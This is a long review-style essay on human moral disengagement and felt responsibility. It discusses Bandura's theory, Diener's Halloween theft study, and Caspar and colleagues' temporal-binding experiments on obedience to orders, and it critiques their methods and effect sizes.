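Their own study allowed that comparison and also varied who would be held responsible for the harm. On Halloween, 1,352 children called at 27 homes in Seattle. A woman told each child to take one sweet, then left the room, which also contained a bowl of coins. An observer watched through a peephole. At some homes, the woman first asked the children for their names and addresses. At others, she said she would hold the smallest child responsible if any extra sweets went missing. The researchers chose the smallest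 child as an easy scapegoat and expected the others to feel free to steal.

| Who in the group gave a name | Stole when nobody had special responsibility | Stole when the smallest child was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 21% of 384 | 11% of 57 |
| Only the smallest child | not tested | 27% of 139 |
| Nobody | 57% of 297 | 80% of 80 |

Children who came alone were less likely to steal than those in groups. Of the children who came alone, 8% stole when they had given their names and 21% when they had not. Copying does not explain the whole difference, because in anonymous groups 58% of the children who reached the bowls first stole something before seeing anyone else do so. But the children had chosen whether to go out alone or with friends, and those who went alone may have been more cautious to begin with.

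The effect of naming a scapegoat depended on whether anyone could get caught. When the woman knew who the smallest child was, only about a quarter of the children stole, even though the others were anonymous and the smallest child would take the blame. Diener and colleagues suggest that the children did not want to get a friend into trouble. When the smallest child was anonymous too, nobody could be held responsible, and four out of five stole. Shifting responsibility to someone else therefore does not seem to be enough to release people from restraint.

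The 80% is less certain than it appears. The statistical tests treated each child as independent, but in most groups the others followed the first child's example, so 80 children provided much less information than 80 separate decisions would have. The researchers also assigned conditions by home rather than by child, and homes in different neighbourhoods may have had different visitors. They did not ask the children how responsible they felt, and said they could not tell whether responsibility had worked through fear of punishment or conscience.

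Bandura cites a laboratory experiment on aggression that Diener and a larger team published in 1975 as evidence for a different mechanism. People attacked someone more cruelly when the activity had a sanitised name than when the researchers called it aggression.

### Responsibility moved up to an authority

Bandura's shock experiment varied whether students shared a decision, but it did not test the effect of someone in charge accepting responsibility for it. For evidence of displacement, he relied mainly on other people's work, especially Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority ordered people to give shocks and said he took full responsibility for the consequences.

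Giving an order is different from offering to take the blame. People may obey because they fear defying an authority, or because they trust the authority to know what is safe, and still feel responsible for the result. To isolate displacement of responsibility, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same order, vary only who accepts responsibility, and ask people how responsible they feel.

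Bandura also cites Nazi camp commandants who said they had only carried out orders. Defendants have an obvious reason to say this whether or not they felt it at the time, so their statements are good evidence that people use the excuse, but not that it made the killing possible.

Bandura argued that authorities in real organisations seldom accept responsibility as openly as Milgram's did. They encourage harm indirectly, avoid asking questions whose answers might incriminate them, and blame overzealous subordinates if the harm becomes public. Subordinates who expect their superiors to take responsibility may therefore find that none of them will.

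Bandura also noticed that people who disowned all responsibility would make poor subordinates, because they would stop working as soon as their superiors left. He distinguished duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions. An effective functionary feels a strong duty but hardly any accountability. This is a problem for studies that measure felt responsibility with a single question. If Ruth's manager tells her to clear the backlog, she may work late to do it and truthfully report that she feels very responsible, without thinking about what happens to the customers whose records she deletes.

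Bandura cites a 1970 experiment by Tilker as evidence that a strong sense of personal responsibility does little to stop people from harming others when they cannot see the suffering.

### What questionnaires add

By 1996, Bandura had a questionnaire to measure moral disengagement, which he and his Italian colleagues gave to 799 schoolchildren aged 10 to 15 in a town near Rome. Children marked how far they agreed with 32 statements, four for each mechanism, that excused things like fighting, lying and theft. The researchers also collected reports of the children's behaviour from parents, teachers and classmates, in case some children rated themselves badly on everything.

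Children who accepted more excuses behaved worse. Among the older pupils, the total score for accepting excuses had a correlation of 0.45 with the delinquency they admitted to and 0.27 with the delinquency their mothers reported. The gap suggests that the first correlation was inflated because both measures came from the same child's answers, but an association remained when mothers reported the delinquency.

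The statements about responsibility had little to do with it. Bandura and colleagues divided the mechanisms into four sets and compared each with misbehaviour:

| Set of excuses | Number of statements | Correlation with delinquency | Correlation with aggression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the act itself seem acceptable | 12 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Dehumanising or blaming the victim | 8 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
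| Playing down the consequences | 4 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Diffusing or displacing responsibility | 8 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

Based on squared correlations, diffusion and displacement of responsibility together accounted for about 4% of the variation in delinquency, compared with 15% for dehumanising and blaming victims. Longer scales usually produce higher correlations, but these two sets had the same number of statements. Disowning responsibility was also among the most widely accepted kinds of excuse, so the weak correlation was not due to children rejecting it. Perhaps many well-behaved children agreed with these excuses because they thought it fair to blame someone less for a small part in a group's mischief.

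The researchers then fitted a path model to the data from the older pupils, using the correlations to estimate the strength of each presumed causal link. The model linked moral disengagement to delinquency both directly and through less kindness towards others, less anticipated guilt and a greater tendency to anger and brooding. The direct path had a strength of 0.20 and the indirect paths a combined strength of 0.23. The factors in the model accounted for 31% of the variation in delinquency. In a second model, for aggression, moral disengagement had only indirect effects.

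Bandura's theory depends most on anticipated guilt, because disengagement is supposed to work by removing the expectation of self-condemnation. Yet the simple correlation between disengagement and anticipated guilt was only −0.18 among these pupils. Either the questionnaires measured one of the two poorly, or most of the association between disengagement and bad behaviour has a source other than reduced guilt.

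Misconduct might also lead to moral disengagement, rather than the reverse. A child who has stolen something may adopt excuses for stealing afterwards, which would produce the same correlations. Bandura and colleagues compared their model with two alternatives, both of which fitted much worse. But both alternatives started from an angry temperament, so neither tested whether misconduct produces the excuses. The researchers advised caution because they had measured everything at about the same time, and they cited laboratory experiments as evidence for the direction of causation. But nobody had measured moral disengagement in those experiments.

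Later surveys have the same limitation. Webber describes a 2010 study by Pornari and Wood in which moral disengagement was associated with physical and online aggression. Webber also describes a 2011 study by Obermann in which bullies scored higher on moral disengagement, whether they identified themselves or their classmates named them. Classmates' reports are a good check on self-reports, but they can't show whether moral disengagement came before the bullying.

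Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo's 2005 study of prison executions compared staff who carried out executions with people who supported the condemned until the execution, such as counsellors and priests, and with guards who had no contact with inmates awaiting execution. Those directly responsible for the killing expressed the most moral disengagement. Nobody assigned these jobs at random, so it is unclear whether the disengagement came before the job or after it. People who already accepted the justifications may have been more willing to join the execution team, and doing the job may also have taught them to justify it. The guard who strapped men's legs to the chair, and who took part in 126 executions, described becoming comfortable with them after he had begun taking part. He told his interviewer that in the early days he would think about it when he got home, "And then, at last, it was just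 another job."

Bandura's theory allows for this, because he thought that people disengage gradually, starting with acts that cause them some discomfort and moving on to worse ones as their self-reproach weakens. Excuses would then be both a result of earlier harm and a cause of later harm, and only an experiment or repeated measurements of the same people could separate the two. People also do not always use the excuse that a theory predicts. In a doctoral thesis, Brennan tested whether people deny victims from another group uniquely human emotions in order to justify harm already done. Participants attributed negative emotions to the victims whether or not those emotions were uniquely human, and their sense of collective responsibility made no difference.

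Webber tried to observe the missing psychological step experimentally. He asked people to kill insects and varied whether descriptions made the insects seem more or less human. People were more willing to kill the insects that seemed less human, killed more of them and felt less guilty. He also measured how much participants used various kinds of moral disengagement, though his results were not fully consistent across the four studies. He could link both the killing and the guilt most often to people's belief that the killing was morally justified, which they could hold while taking full responsibility for it.

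## Acting under orders and the sense of agency

Bandura cited Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments as evidence for displaced responsibility. Milgram argued that people under orders enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as passive agents of the authority and give up responsibility to it.

Milgram's participants claimed they had only followed orders, but such claims may be excuses. *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) therefore used temporal binding.

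### How the timing task works

In each trial, the participant presses a key whenever she likes and hears a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later. She then writes down her estimate of the gap in milliseconds. She knows that the gap varies and never exceeds a second, but not that it has only three possible lengths. She does this 60 times in each condition, 20 times at each length, and the researchers average her estimates.

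The real gaps average 500 milliseconds in every condition, so a difference in estimates between conditions must come from the participant's judgement. For comparison, the experimenter sometimes pushes the participant's finger down on the key at a moment she can't predict. The tone follows as before, but she did not decide to press. In earlier studies, people judged the gap to be longer after a passive movement like this than after a voluntary one. If following an order makes a key press feel less like one's own act, estimates should be longer under orders too.

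In an older version of the task, participants watch a rotating clock pointer and report where it was when they pressed the key or heard the tone. According to *Decoding time from space*, when the two occur together, participants usually report the press as later and the tone as earlier than when each occurs alone. Unlike a single estimate of the gap, the clock can therefore show which of the two has shifted. Whether either version measures agency remains in dispute, as *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* acknowledges, and participants in the virtual-reality study *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* showed no binding.

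### Orders to take money or give shocks

For their first experiment, in London, Caspar and colleagues recruited 60 female students in pairs of strangers and analysed data from 58. One woman in each pair was the "agent" and the other the "victim", and they swapped roles halfway through. In most pairs, the agent had one key that took five pence from the victim and another that left her money alone. In the rest, one key earned the agent five pence and gave the victim a painful electric shock, which made her hand visibly twitch. The women knew the harm was real because each took a turn at receiving it, whereas Milgram's victim was an actor, and some of his participants may have suspected this.

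Each agent first chose freely while the experimenter looked elsewhere, and harmed the victim on a little over half of these trials. The experimenter then stood next to the agent, watched her and told her before each key press whether to harm the victim. The average estimate was 370 milliseconds when agents chose freely and 437 milliseconds when they followed orders. Estimates under orders did not differ significantly from those after passive movements.

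The second experiment, in Brussels, used only shocks. With 20 women, the average estimate rose from 366 to 424.5 milliseconds under orders. At the end of the session, participants also rated how responsible they had felt in each condition:

| Condition | Rated responsibility |
|---|---|
| Chose freely whether to give a shock | 87% |
| Pressed a key that had no consequences for anyone | 56% |
| Followed the experimenter's orders | 35% |
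| Had a finger pushed down by the experimenter | 18% |

Caspar and colleagues used scalp electrodes to record the N1, a dip in electrical activity about a tenth of a second after a sound. The dip measured 10.7 microvolts when participants had chosen freely and 8.2 when they had followed orders, although the tone they heard was identical and equally predictable in both cases. The researchers took this to mean that people process the results of their actions less fully under orders. El Zein and colleagues similarly found weaker brain responses to outcomes when people shared a decision.

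Caspar and colleagues concluded that acting under orders may feel closer to a passive movement than to a fully voluntary one. The interval estimates fit this conclusion better than the other two measures do. Participants felt about twice as responsible when they followed orders as when the experimenter pushed their finger down. The N1 was also smaller under orders than after passive movements. If its size reflected agency alone, people would have had less agency when they pressed the key themselves than when somebody else moved their finger. Perhaps having an experimenter stand close by and give commands drew attention away from the tone.

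In both experiments, orders lengthened agents' time estimates whether or not anyone was harmed. Agents ordered to leave the victim alone still judged the gap to be longer than when they freely chose to do so. In Bandura's theory, people displace responsibility to avoid condemning themselves, but agents who spared the victim had nothing to condemn themselves for. The longer estimates therefore seem to come from following instructions in general. Caspar, Beyer and colleagues later wrote in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (2021) that they did not claim people under orders strategically displace responsibility for harm. However, the experimenter mixed harmful and harmless orders, so even agents given a harmless order were taking part in a task about hurting someone.

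The 2016 design did not rule out other explanations. Free choice always came before orders, so that agents would not copy the experimenter's pattern when they chose for themselves. Boredom or practice might have changed the later estimates. The experimenter also stood over the agent only when giving orders, so her presence could have had its own effect. The orders were mild by Milgram's standards, since both women had agreed to the shocks and had set their own pain thresholds. The results are therefore weak evidence of what Milgram's participants felt when they believed they were seriously injuring a man.

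### The Utrecht replication

In *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action*, Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024) repeated the money version at Utrecht University with several changes. They ran it online, and the experimenter left the meeting before the task began, so only a recorded voice gave orders. Participants were always agents, and the victim was not a real participant. Half of the participants, chosen at random, made free choices first, and the other half received orders first.

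The 42 people in the analysis estimated an average of 348 milliseconds when they chose freely and 370 milliseconds under orders (*p* = 0.002). Neither the sequence of conditions nor the presence of harm changed the effect, so the fixed sequence used in 2016 is unlikely to have produced the original result.

But the gap was only 21 milliseconds, less than a third of the 67 milliseconds in the first 2016 experiment. Dividing it by the ordinary spread between people gives a *d* of about 0.17, compared with 0.47 for the second 2016 experiment. The *p*-value may also overstate the certainty of the result. The test had nearly 5,000 degrees of freedom, which suggests that it used individual trials and did not account for differences in how much orders affected each person.

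Akyüz and colleagues suggest that noise from participants' uncontrolled surroundings led to an underestimate, but this does not convincingly explain the whole difference. Estimates varied between people about as much as they had in 2016, and random noise makes an average less precise without shifting it in one direction. More likely, recorded orders carried less force than orders from somebody standing beside the participant. Some participants may also have doubted that they were taking money from a real person, which the researchers did not check. Or the 2016 experiments may have overestimated the effect, as small studies with significant results often do.

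The sequence of conditions had no detectable effect on participants' interval estimates, but it evidently affected their behaviour and how free they said they felt. People who started with free choices took money on 36% of the free-choice trials, compared with 14% for people who started under orders. Those who started under orders also rated their free choices as less free.

### How large the effect is

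In 2018, Caspar and colleagues published two experiments in which a fellow volunteer gave the orders. The second addressed a further objection to the 2016 design. In that design, an instruction came just before the key press only when agents were under orders, and an extra event might itself change how people judge time. In the new experiment, the commander's instruction appeared on the agent's screen in every condition. The agent had to follow it in some blocks and could ignore it in others. Agents still gave longer time estimates when they had to follow it.

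In the 2021 study, people gave shocks either inside a brain scanner or at an ordinary computer. A recorded voice said "You can decide" before free choices, so here too every key press followed a message.

| Experiment | People | Free choice | Under orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, London | 58 | 370 ms | 437 ms | 67 ms |
| 2016, Brussels | 20 | 366 ms | 424.5 ms | 58.5 ms |
| 2018, spoken orders | 35 | 437 ms | 487 ms | 50 ms |
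| 2018, orders on a screen | 31 | 372 ms | 413 ms | 41 ms |
| 2021, ordinary computer | 25 | 308 ms | 324 ms | 16 ms |
| 2021, brain scanner | 25 | 427 ms | 426 ms | −1 ms |
| 2024, Utrecht | 42 | 348 ms | 370 ms | 21 ms |

The 2021 study reported the average error in people's judgements, so its estimates in the table come from subtracting that error from a true average of 500 milliseconds.

Six of the seven differences are in the predicted direction, so orders probably lengthen estimates on average. But the two differences from 2016 are the largest, so a researcher planning a new study should expect a smaller one. The experiments also differ in who gave the orders and how close that person was, so the decline over time has several possible causes.

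Emilie Caspar is an author of every experiment in the table except the Utrecht one. She also co-wrote most of the other studies of orders discussed below, with colleagues in Brussels, London, Ghent and Amsterdam. The group's studies share a task and rules for excluding data, so a flaw in either could affect all their results in the same way. This is no reason to dismiss them, and the group has published results that contradicted its predictions. But the smaller Utrecht estimate deserves more weight than its 42 participants alone would justify.

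### People whose estimates did not change

On average, orders made no difference to the interval estimates of the 25 people in the scanner. Caspar and colleagues suggest that the orders had less force because the experimenter was in another room. They point out that Milgram's participants disobeyed much more often when the experimenter gave orders by telephone. But ratings of responsibility fell by nearly two-thirds under orders, both inside and outside the scanner. If distance had weakened the orders, the ratings should have fallen less in the scanner.

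The scanner may have affected the timing task instead. Participants there could not see their own hands and showed much less binding overall than people at the computer. Yet they were about as accurate, so the scanner had not made them generally bad at judging time.

The average was zero, but some participants' estimates lengthened considerably under orders while others' shortened. Participants whose estimates lengthened least, and those whose responsibility ratings fell least, had relatively more activity under orders in the medial frontal gyrus, near the midline at the front of the brain. Caspar and colleagues interpret this activity as a sign that some people continue to exercise their will while carrying out an order. They suggest that this might protect people from obeying when they should not.

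The study provides only tentative support for this idea. The result comes from 25 people and a search across the whole brain. The researchers note that the region also becomes active when two plans of action conflict, so the activity may reflect reluctance to obey rather than a stronger feeling of control. The study also could not test whether the activity makes people less likely to obey, because participants disobeyed only about one order in 34.

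People who obey orders for a living might respond differently from students. *Neural correlates of the sense of agency* (2025), from researchers in Ghent and Brussels, used brain scans to compare civilians with military officer cadets. Temporal binding was weaker when participants followed orders than when they chose freely, and no differences between the two groups remained after correction for multiple tests. The researchers concluded that people's daily environment has little influence on how the brain handles such decisions. But not finding a difference doesn't show that none exists, and cadets are still in training.

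### Giving orders and passing them on

In one of Milgram's variations, participants watched another person give the shocks instead of giving them themselves. The share who obeyed to the end rose from 65% to 92.5%. In 2018, Caspar and colleagues used the term "socially optimistic" for the hypothesis that if the person who acts feels less in control, the person who gives the order feels more in control, so somebody still experiences the harm as their own doing.

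Their first experiment that year went against it, since commanders' estimates were about the same when they gave the orders (477 milliseconds) as when they only watched (475 milliseconds). But the commanders had given their orders aloud, and temporal binding may depend partly on moving one's own body. In the second experiment, commanders pressed a key to send each order and estimated the gap between that key press and the tone. Their estimates still did not differ significantly between orders that the agent had to follow and orders that she could ignore. This gap included the agent's response time, however, which made it longer and more variable.

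The commanders' ratings depended much more on the power they had. They rated their responsibility at 90% when the agent had to obey and 42% when she could ignore them. In a third condition, the computer often changed the order, so the instruction on the agent's screen had no reliable relation to the commander's choice. Commanders then rated their responsibility at 64%.

The agents knew that the computer was doing this, but their responses barely differed. They estimated 411 milliseconds when the instruction was random and 413 milliseconds when it came from the commander, and rated their responsibility at 36% and 37%. Since a random instruction expresses nobody's wishes, agents may have felt less in control because they had lost their choice, much as participants in Faas and colleagues' drone task felt less responsible with only one option. But the experimenter had told the agents to follow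 whatever appeared on the screen, so even the random instructions had an authority behind them.

Many people in organisations pass on orders that they neither decide on nor carry out. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, compared this role with giving orders in a study of 48 people. In one condition, participants relayed the experimenter's orders to a human agent, who gave the shocks. In the other two, they chose the orders themselves and sent them to either a human agent or a simple machine that pressed the button. They rated their responsibility at 56% when they relayed orders, 76% when they commanded a human and 86% when they commanded the machine.

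The low rating for relaying orders makes sense, since the experimenter had made the decision. Participants also felt less responsible when commanding the human than when commanding the machine, although they were equally free to decide in both cases and both agents always did as instructed. They seem to have assigned some responsibility to the human that they did not assign to the machine. Their brains also responded more strongly to the sight of a shock when the machine had delivered it. Yet feeling more responsible did not lead them to order fewer shocks, as they ordered almost exactly the same number in both conditions, about 22.5 out of 60.

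Interval estimates were about the same in all three conditions, and a Bayesian analysis, which can provide evidence for the absence of an effect, favoured no difference. Commanding and relaying may both involve a strong sense of agency, or both may involve a weak one. The researchers could not tell which, because no participant gave shocks directly. The 2025 scanner study makes the result harder to interpret, since it found weaker binding under orders even among participants in the commander's role.

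### Refusing an order

It is hard to test whether refusing an order restores the sense of agency that following one may weaken, because participants seldom refuse. In the second 2018 experiment, agents who could ignore the commander's instructions did so about a third of the time, but disobeying did not reliably shorten their estimates.

*Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025) compared 53 officer cadets with 56 civilians from an earlier study. To encourage refusals, the researchers told participants that the experimenter could not force them to do anything. The experimenter ordered a shock on two-thirds of the trials. Cadets refused less often than civilians, but every cadet refused at least once.

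The interval estimates showed the opposite of the expected pattern. On average, participants underestimated the gap by 52 milliseconds when they obeyed and by only 5 milliseconds when they disobeyed. On the usual interpretation, they felt less in control when they disobeyed. In scores standardised for each person, this difference was especially clear among the cadets. But cadets who refused more orders tended to give shorter estimates overall, which suggests a stronger sense of agency. The correlation between refusals and estimates was −0.43 with standardised scores and −0.29 with errors in milliseconds.

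The difference between obeying and disobeying may not be real, since the Bayesian tests were inconclusive. Many participants also refused only a few orders, so their averages for disobedience are based on few trials. If the difference is real, the permission to refuse may help to explain it. Participants who knew they could refuse were also making a choice when they obeyed, so there was less reason to expect longer time estimates after obeying. That would explain similar estimates after obeying and refusing, but not longer ones after refusing. Refusing may have been stressful enough to distort people's judgements of time, in which case the estimates are weak evidence about agency.

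Le and Caspar, in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, found the opposite with 62 people in Ghent. Participants underestimated the gap by 107.5 milliseconds when they refused to give a shock and by 76.5 milliseconds when they obeyed and gave one. Le and Caspar suggest that refusing an immoral order may restore people's feeling of being in control.

Their own data favour a different explanation. When participants obeyed an order not to give a shock, they underestimated the gap by 99.7 milliseconds, which was not significantly different from when they refused to give one. The victim received no shock in either case, so the estimates varied with whether a shock was given rather than with whether the participant obeyed. The procedure alone could have produced this pattern, because people often judge an interval to be longer when something happens in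 it. The shock came immediately after the key press and the tone came later, so on shock trials participants saw the victim's hand twitch during the gap they were judging.

Other studies differ on whether harm lengthens or shortens estimates. In both 2018 experiments, where the shock coincided with the tone, people judged the gap longer when they gave a shock. In the money version of the 2016 experiment, people judged it shorter when they took money (352 milliseconds) than when they did not (375 milliseconds).

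Le and Caspar also tested Milgram's theory against a rival theory, engaged followership, in which people obey because they identify with the experimenter and share his goals. Milgram's theory suggests that people who identify strongly with the experimenter should find it easier to hand over control, and so have a weaker sense of agency when they obey, whereas engaged followership suggests that they should have a stronger one because they are pursuing a goal they have adopted.

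The researchers divided participants into two groups according to how much they said they identified with the experimenter. The groups did not differ in how often they refused orders or how responsible they felt, which counts against engaged followership as an explanation of obedience here. In standardised scores, only people with low identification gave shorter time estimates when they refused to give a shock than when they obeyed and gave one. The two groups showed no such difference when the estimates were analysed in milliseconds. Because this result depends on how the estimates are scored, it is too fragile to decide between the theories.

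## Whether the timing measure tracks responsibility

A change of a few tens of milliseconds in judged time would interest few people if it had no bearing on responsibility. In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, Caspar and colleagues connect the two. They write that studies have linked temporal binding to the sense of agency, that the sense of agency is tightly linked to responsibility, and that a weaker sense of agency under orders is therefore relevant to legal cases. The argument usually built on the coercion experiments goes one step further:

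1. Orders weaken temporal binding.
2. Weaker binding means a weaker sense of agency.
3. A weaker sense of agency means less felt responsibility.
4. People who feel less responsible are more likely to comply with harmful orders.

Popular accounts tend to run these claims together. The 2025 brain-scanning study of officer cadets and civilians used temporal binding to assess the sense of agency in 43 people. The press release about it had the title AlphaGalileo's *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?*

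### Orders and free choice

Most of the coercion experiments found longer time estimates under orders, although the later differences were smaller than those from 2016. Research on choice in general has found a similar pattern. *Feeling in control when things go well* (Mariano, Devoto and Zapparoli, 2025) is a meta-analysis of how good and bad outcomes affect binding. It covered 21 studies and more than a thousand people, according to the Bial Foundation's *Did you know that the control you feel influences your action?* (2025). Binding occurred whether the outcome was good or bad, and it was significantly stronger when people chose their actions freely.

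Mariano and colleagues also found that binding was generally stronger after good outcomes than after bad ones, but the pattern was reversed in some studies with morally charged or painful outcomes. The coercion experiments involve outcomes of this kind, so the general pattern may not apply to them.

People can lose a choice without anyone giving them an order. *Choice effects on temporal binding of action and outcomes* (2024), from Utrecht University, notes that only some earlier studies had found weaker binding when choice was limited. Its own two experiments found this effect, but it gradually vanished over time. Since an order limits choice, this supports the claim that orders weaken binding, but it suggests that authority may not be what matters. An effect that fades during an experiment would also poorly explain how somebody behaves after months in a job.

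### What else changes binding

*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), by Zhao, Dang and colleagues, is the largest recent summary of the clock method, a meta-analysis of 75 published studies. The judged time of the key press shifted modestly (action binding), while the judged time of the tone shifted by a large amount (outcome binding). Both shifts were larger when the action was more voluntary.

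This is good evidence that binding responds to how voluntary an action is. But outcome binding also depended on which sense detected the outcome, whether the outcome was pleasant, and how long it took to arrive. So a researcher who sees binding weaken can't conclude that the person felt less in control without ruling out these other causes. Zhao and colleagues also analysed 48 brain-imaging studies of agency, but none used temporal binding, so this analysis isn't direct evidence that binding and the feeling of control share a source in the brain.

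Most of the coercion experiments used single estimates of the interval instead of a clock. An earlier meta-analysis put the average binding effect for that method at a *d* of only 0.30, according to Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) in *Intentional Binding*. They suspected that even this effect might have little to do with agency. In a typical study, participants press a key and hear a tone in one condition, and just listen to two tones in the other. The conditions differ in whether participants move as well as in whether they feel in control, and movement is known to distort judgements of time.

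Gutzeit and colleagues first reproduced the usual result. Forty people saw shapes on a screen. In one condition, they pressed a key and a white shape turned yellow 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later. In the other, a shape appeared and turned yellow by itself. Participants then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the interval had lasted. They underestimated it by 149 milliseconds when they had pressed a key and by 79 milliseconds when they had only watched.

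In the second experiment, another 40 people pressed a key in both conditions. In the comparison condition, the shapes now changed colour at random from the start of the trial, so the final change, which followed the key press, looked as if it would have happened anyway. Participants felt far less responsible for this change, yet the difference in judged time disappeared. The data were about seven times as likely if binding was the same in both conditions as if it differed by roughly the amount earlier studies had found.

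The coercion experiments do not have the flaw that Gutzeit and colleagues identified, because participants pressed a key both when they chose freely and when they followed orders. A large change in how responsible people felt for an outcome left binding unchanged, which is more damaging to the claim that binding measures the sense of agency. One possible reply is that participants did cause the last colour change and may have sensed this. The researchers also found no difference in binding among the ten people whose ratings were lowest when the change seemed random, but ten people are too few to settle the matter.

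In *The role of intentionality, predictability and their interactions*, Pech, Berry and Cleeremans varied choice and predictability separately. Participants saw a grid of nine words and either chose one freely, pressed the key for a word the computer had outlined, or watched the computer select one. A tone then sounded and a picture appeared. In some blocks the picture always matched the selected word, and in others it matched one time in three or one time in nine.

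The table compares these results with those of the second colour-change experiment. The real intervals averaged 500 milliseconds throughout, and a shorter judged interval means stronger binding. The ratings in the first row are of responsibility for the colour change, and those in the other rows combine answers to ten questions about agency.

| What differed | Average rating out of 100 | Average judged interval |
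|---|---|---|
| Colour change seemed to follow from the key press, or seemed random | 79 or 26 | 369 or 357 ms |
| Participant chose the word, or followed a cue | 61 or 30 | 394 or 402 ms |
| Picture always matched the word, or matched one time in nine | 43 or 38 | 373 or 407 ms |

Choice doubled people's ratings in the word experiment, but the data were inconclusive on whether it affected binding. Predictability clearly affected binding but had only a small effect on the ratings. People also judged the interval to be shorter when they watched the computer select a word (382 milliseconds) than when they pressed the key for an outlined one. A shorter judged interval is usually interpreted as a stronger feeling of control, which would mean that people felt more in control when they only watched. The virtual-reality study *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* had a similar result.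 At the two longer delays, people compressed the interval more for passive actions than for active ones.

Some researchers think that binding reflects causation. Hoerl et al. point out in *Temporal binding, causation and agency* that people also judge an interval to be shorter when they merely watch one event cause another. They argue that this need not conflict with the agency interpretation. A voluntary action might be one kind of cause among many. Binding would then still occur when people act, but it would not be specific to acting. The random colour changes are a problem for this account too, because binding was just as strong when people saw no causal link. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that people may compress the time between any two events that seem to belong together, even if their only connection is that they occur in the same trial.

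None of these accounts easily explains the effect of orders, since the key caused the tone just as reliably whether or not the participant had a choice. Attention may explain it better, because someone who has to listen to an order and remember which key to press has less attention left for the interval. Gutzeit and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Schwarz and Weller in which an irrelevant colour change on the clock hand shifted people's time judgements towards the moment of the change, and could even reverse the usual binding effect. *A spatial-attentional mechanism underlies action-related distortions of time judgment* also cautions that attention may be a critical confounding factor in clock experiments.

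### When ratings and binding disagree

Binding correlates only weakly with ratings of control, according to *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies*. If the two measured the same feeling, people with stronger binding should usually report more control. In that study of 29 people, those with stronger obsessive-compulsive tendencies reported less control over their lives but showed normal binding. An earlier study of 102 people found nearly the opposite, with weaker binding and higher reported control among those with stronger tendencies.

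Outcomes can also move the two measures in different directions. Reis, Weller and Muth (2022), in *To follow or not to follow*, found that good outcomes raised people's ratings of agency while bad outcomes strengthened binding. Practice may also separate the measures, since people generally report more control as they get better at a task, but in *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, binding weakened as they learned. In a 2026 experiment with people supervising an automated system, described in the next section, the two measures moved in opposite directions.

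Noise could account for some of the weak correlations. *A comparison of temporal binding across different tasks* (de Azevedo, Buehner and Cravo, 2023) notes that an effect can be reliable in experiments but unreliable for comparing individuals. If orders lengthened everybody's estimates by exactly 40 milliseconds, the average effect would be easy to detect, but any differences between people in the measured effect would be measurement error. A correlation can't be strong when one of the measures is mostly error. Suppose the true correlation between two feelings is 0.5, and 40% of the variation in one measure and 80% in the other is real. The expected correlation between the measures is then 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.28.

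This defence works for correlations between people, but it does not explain why a change that cut average ratings from 79 to 26 had no effect on average binding.

Haggard, who helped introduce the measure in 2002, would not expect ratings and binding to agree completely, because he distinguishes the experience of agency from judgements about it. He observes that "Did you do that?" is a strange question to ask somebody who has obviously just pressed a key. People seldom make such judgements outside law courts. When asked, they may reason about the situation, so a rating could change while the experience stayed the same.

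He also cites evidence that binding is stronger for one's own voluntary actions. A 2022 meta-analysis found binding when people watched somebody else act, but significantly less than for their own movements. This fits the view that causation produces some binding and agency adds more. In *The enhancement of temporal binding effect after negative social feedback* (2024), negative feedback strengthened binding only when people had acted voluntarily and caused the outcome.

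The two measures sometimes change together. In *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency*, people gazed into a mirror to induce dissociation, a sense of detachment from oneself, and both measures fell. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that binding was related to people's sense of agency when they acted with another person, but not when they acted with a computer.

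Binding therefore probably has some connection with voluntary action, but so many other things affect it that a longer estimate alone doesn't show that somebody felt less in control. Under Haggard's distinction, a mismatch between binding and people's ratings doesn't count against the measure. A match is then only weak evidence in its favour, so comparing the two, the easiest way of checking the measure, is no longer much of a test.

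### From control to responsibility

Even if binding measured the experience of control perfectly, it might be a poor measure of felt responsibility. Ruth, the database reviewer, could feel fully in control as she clicks "approve" and still think that only her manager should answer for the deletion. Her manager could feel entirely responsible while far from the keyboard. The commanders in Caspar and colleagues' Brussels experiment were in roughly the manager's position. They rated their responsibility highly but didn't show stronger binding.

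Haggard's distinction widens this gap. Holding oneself responsible for an outcome involves judging what one did and should have done. The more sharply a defender of binding separates the experience of agency from such judgements, the more evidence they need that changing one changes the other.

The coercion results are poor evidence that the timing measure tracks responsibility, because even orders to leave the victim alone lengthened people's time estimates. A loss of moral responsibility presumably didn't cause that increase, so it is hard to see why longer estimates should indicate such a loss in people who gave a shock.

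The size of the effect does not show whether the measure tracks responsibility either. Making the picture less predictable in the word experiment lengthened estimates about as much as orders did in some of the coercion experiments, and nobody would say that a mismatched picture relieves a person of moral responsibility. There is no agreed way to convert milliseconds into degrees of responsibility, and no known threshold beyond which a longer estimate means that a person no longer feels responsible.

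Self-reports measure something much closer to responsibility than the timing measure does, and agents' ratings in the Brussels experiment fell by more than half under orders. But the agents had just given painful shocks to somebody they had met that day, and "I was told to" is the obvious excuse. Researchers adopted the timing measure to avoid such excuses, so they can't ignore that possibility when the ratings agree with the timing.

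The ratings may also be accurate, since an agent who follows orders has not decided whether the victim gets a shock. Asking separately about harmful and harmless orders would help distinguish these possibilities, because nobody needs an excuse for sparing a victim. If ratings fell equally after both kinds of order, people would probably be describing their lack of choice. A larger fall after harmful orders would fit excuse-making better, though it could also mean that people displace responsibility, as Bandura described, and really do feel less responsible.

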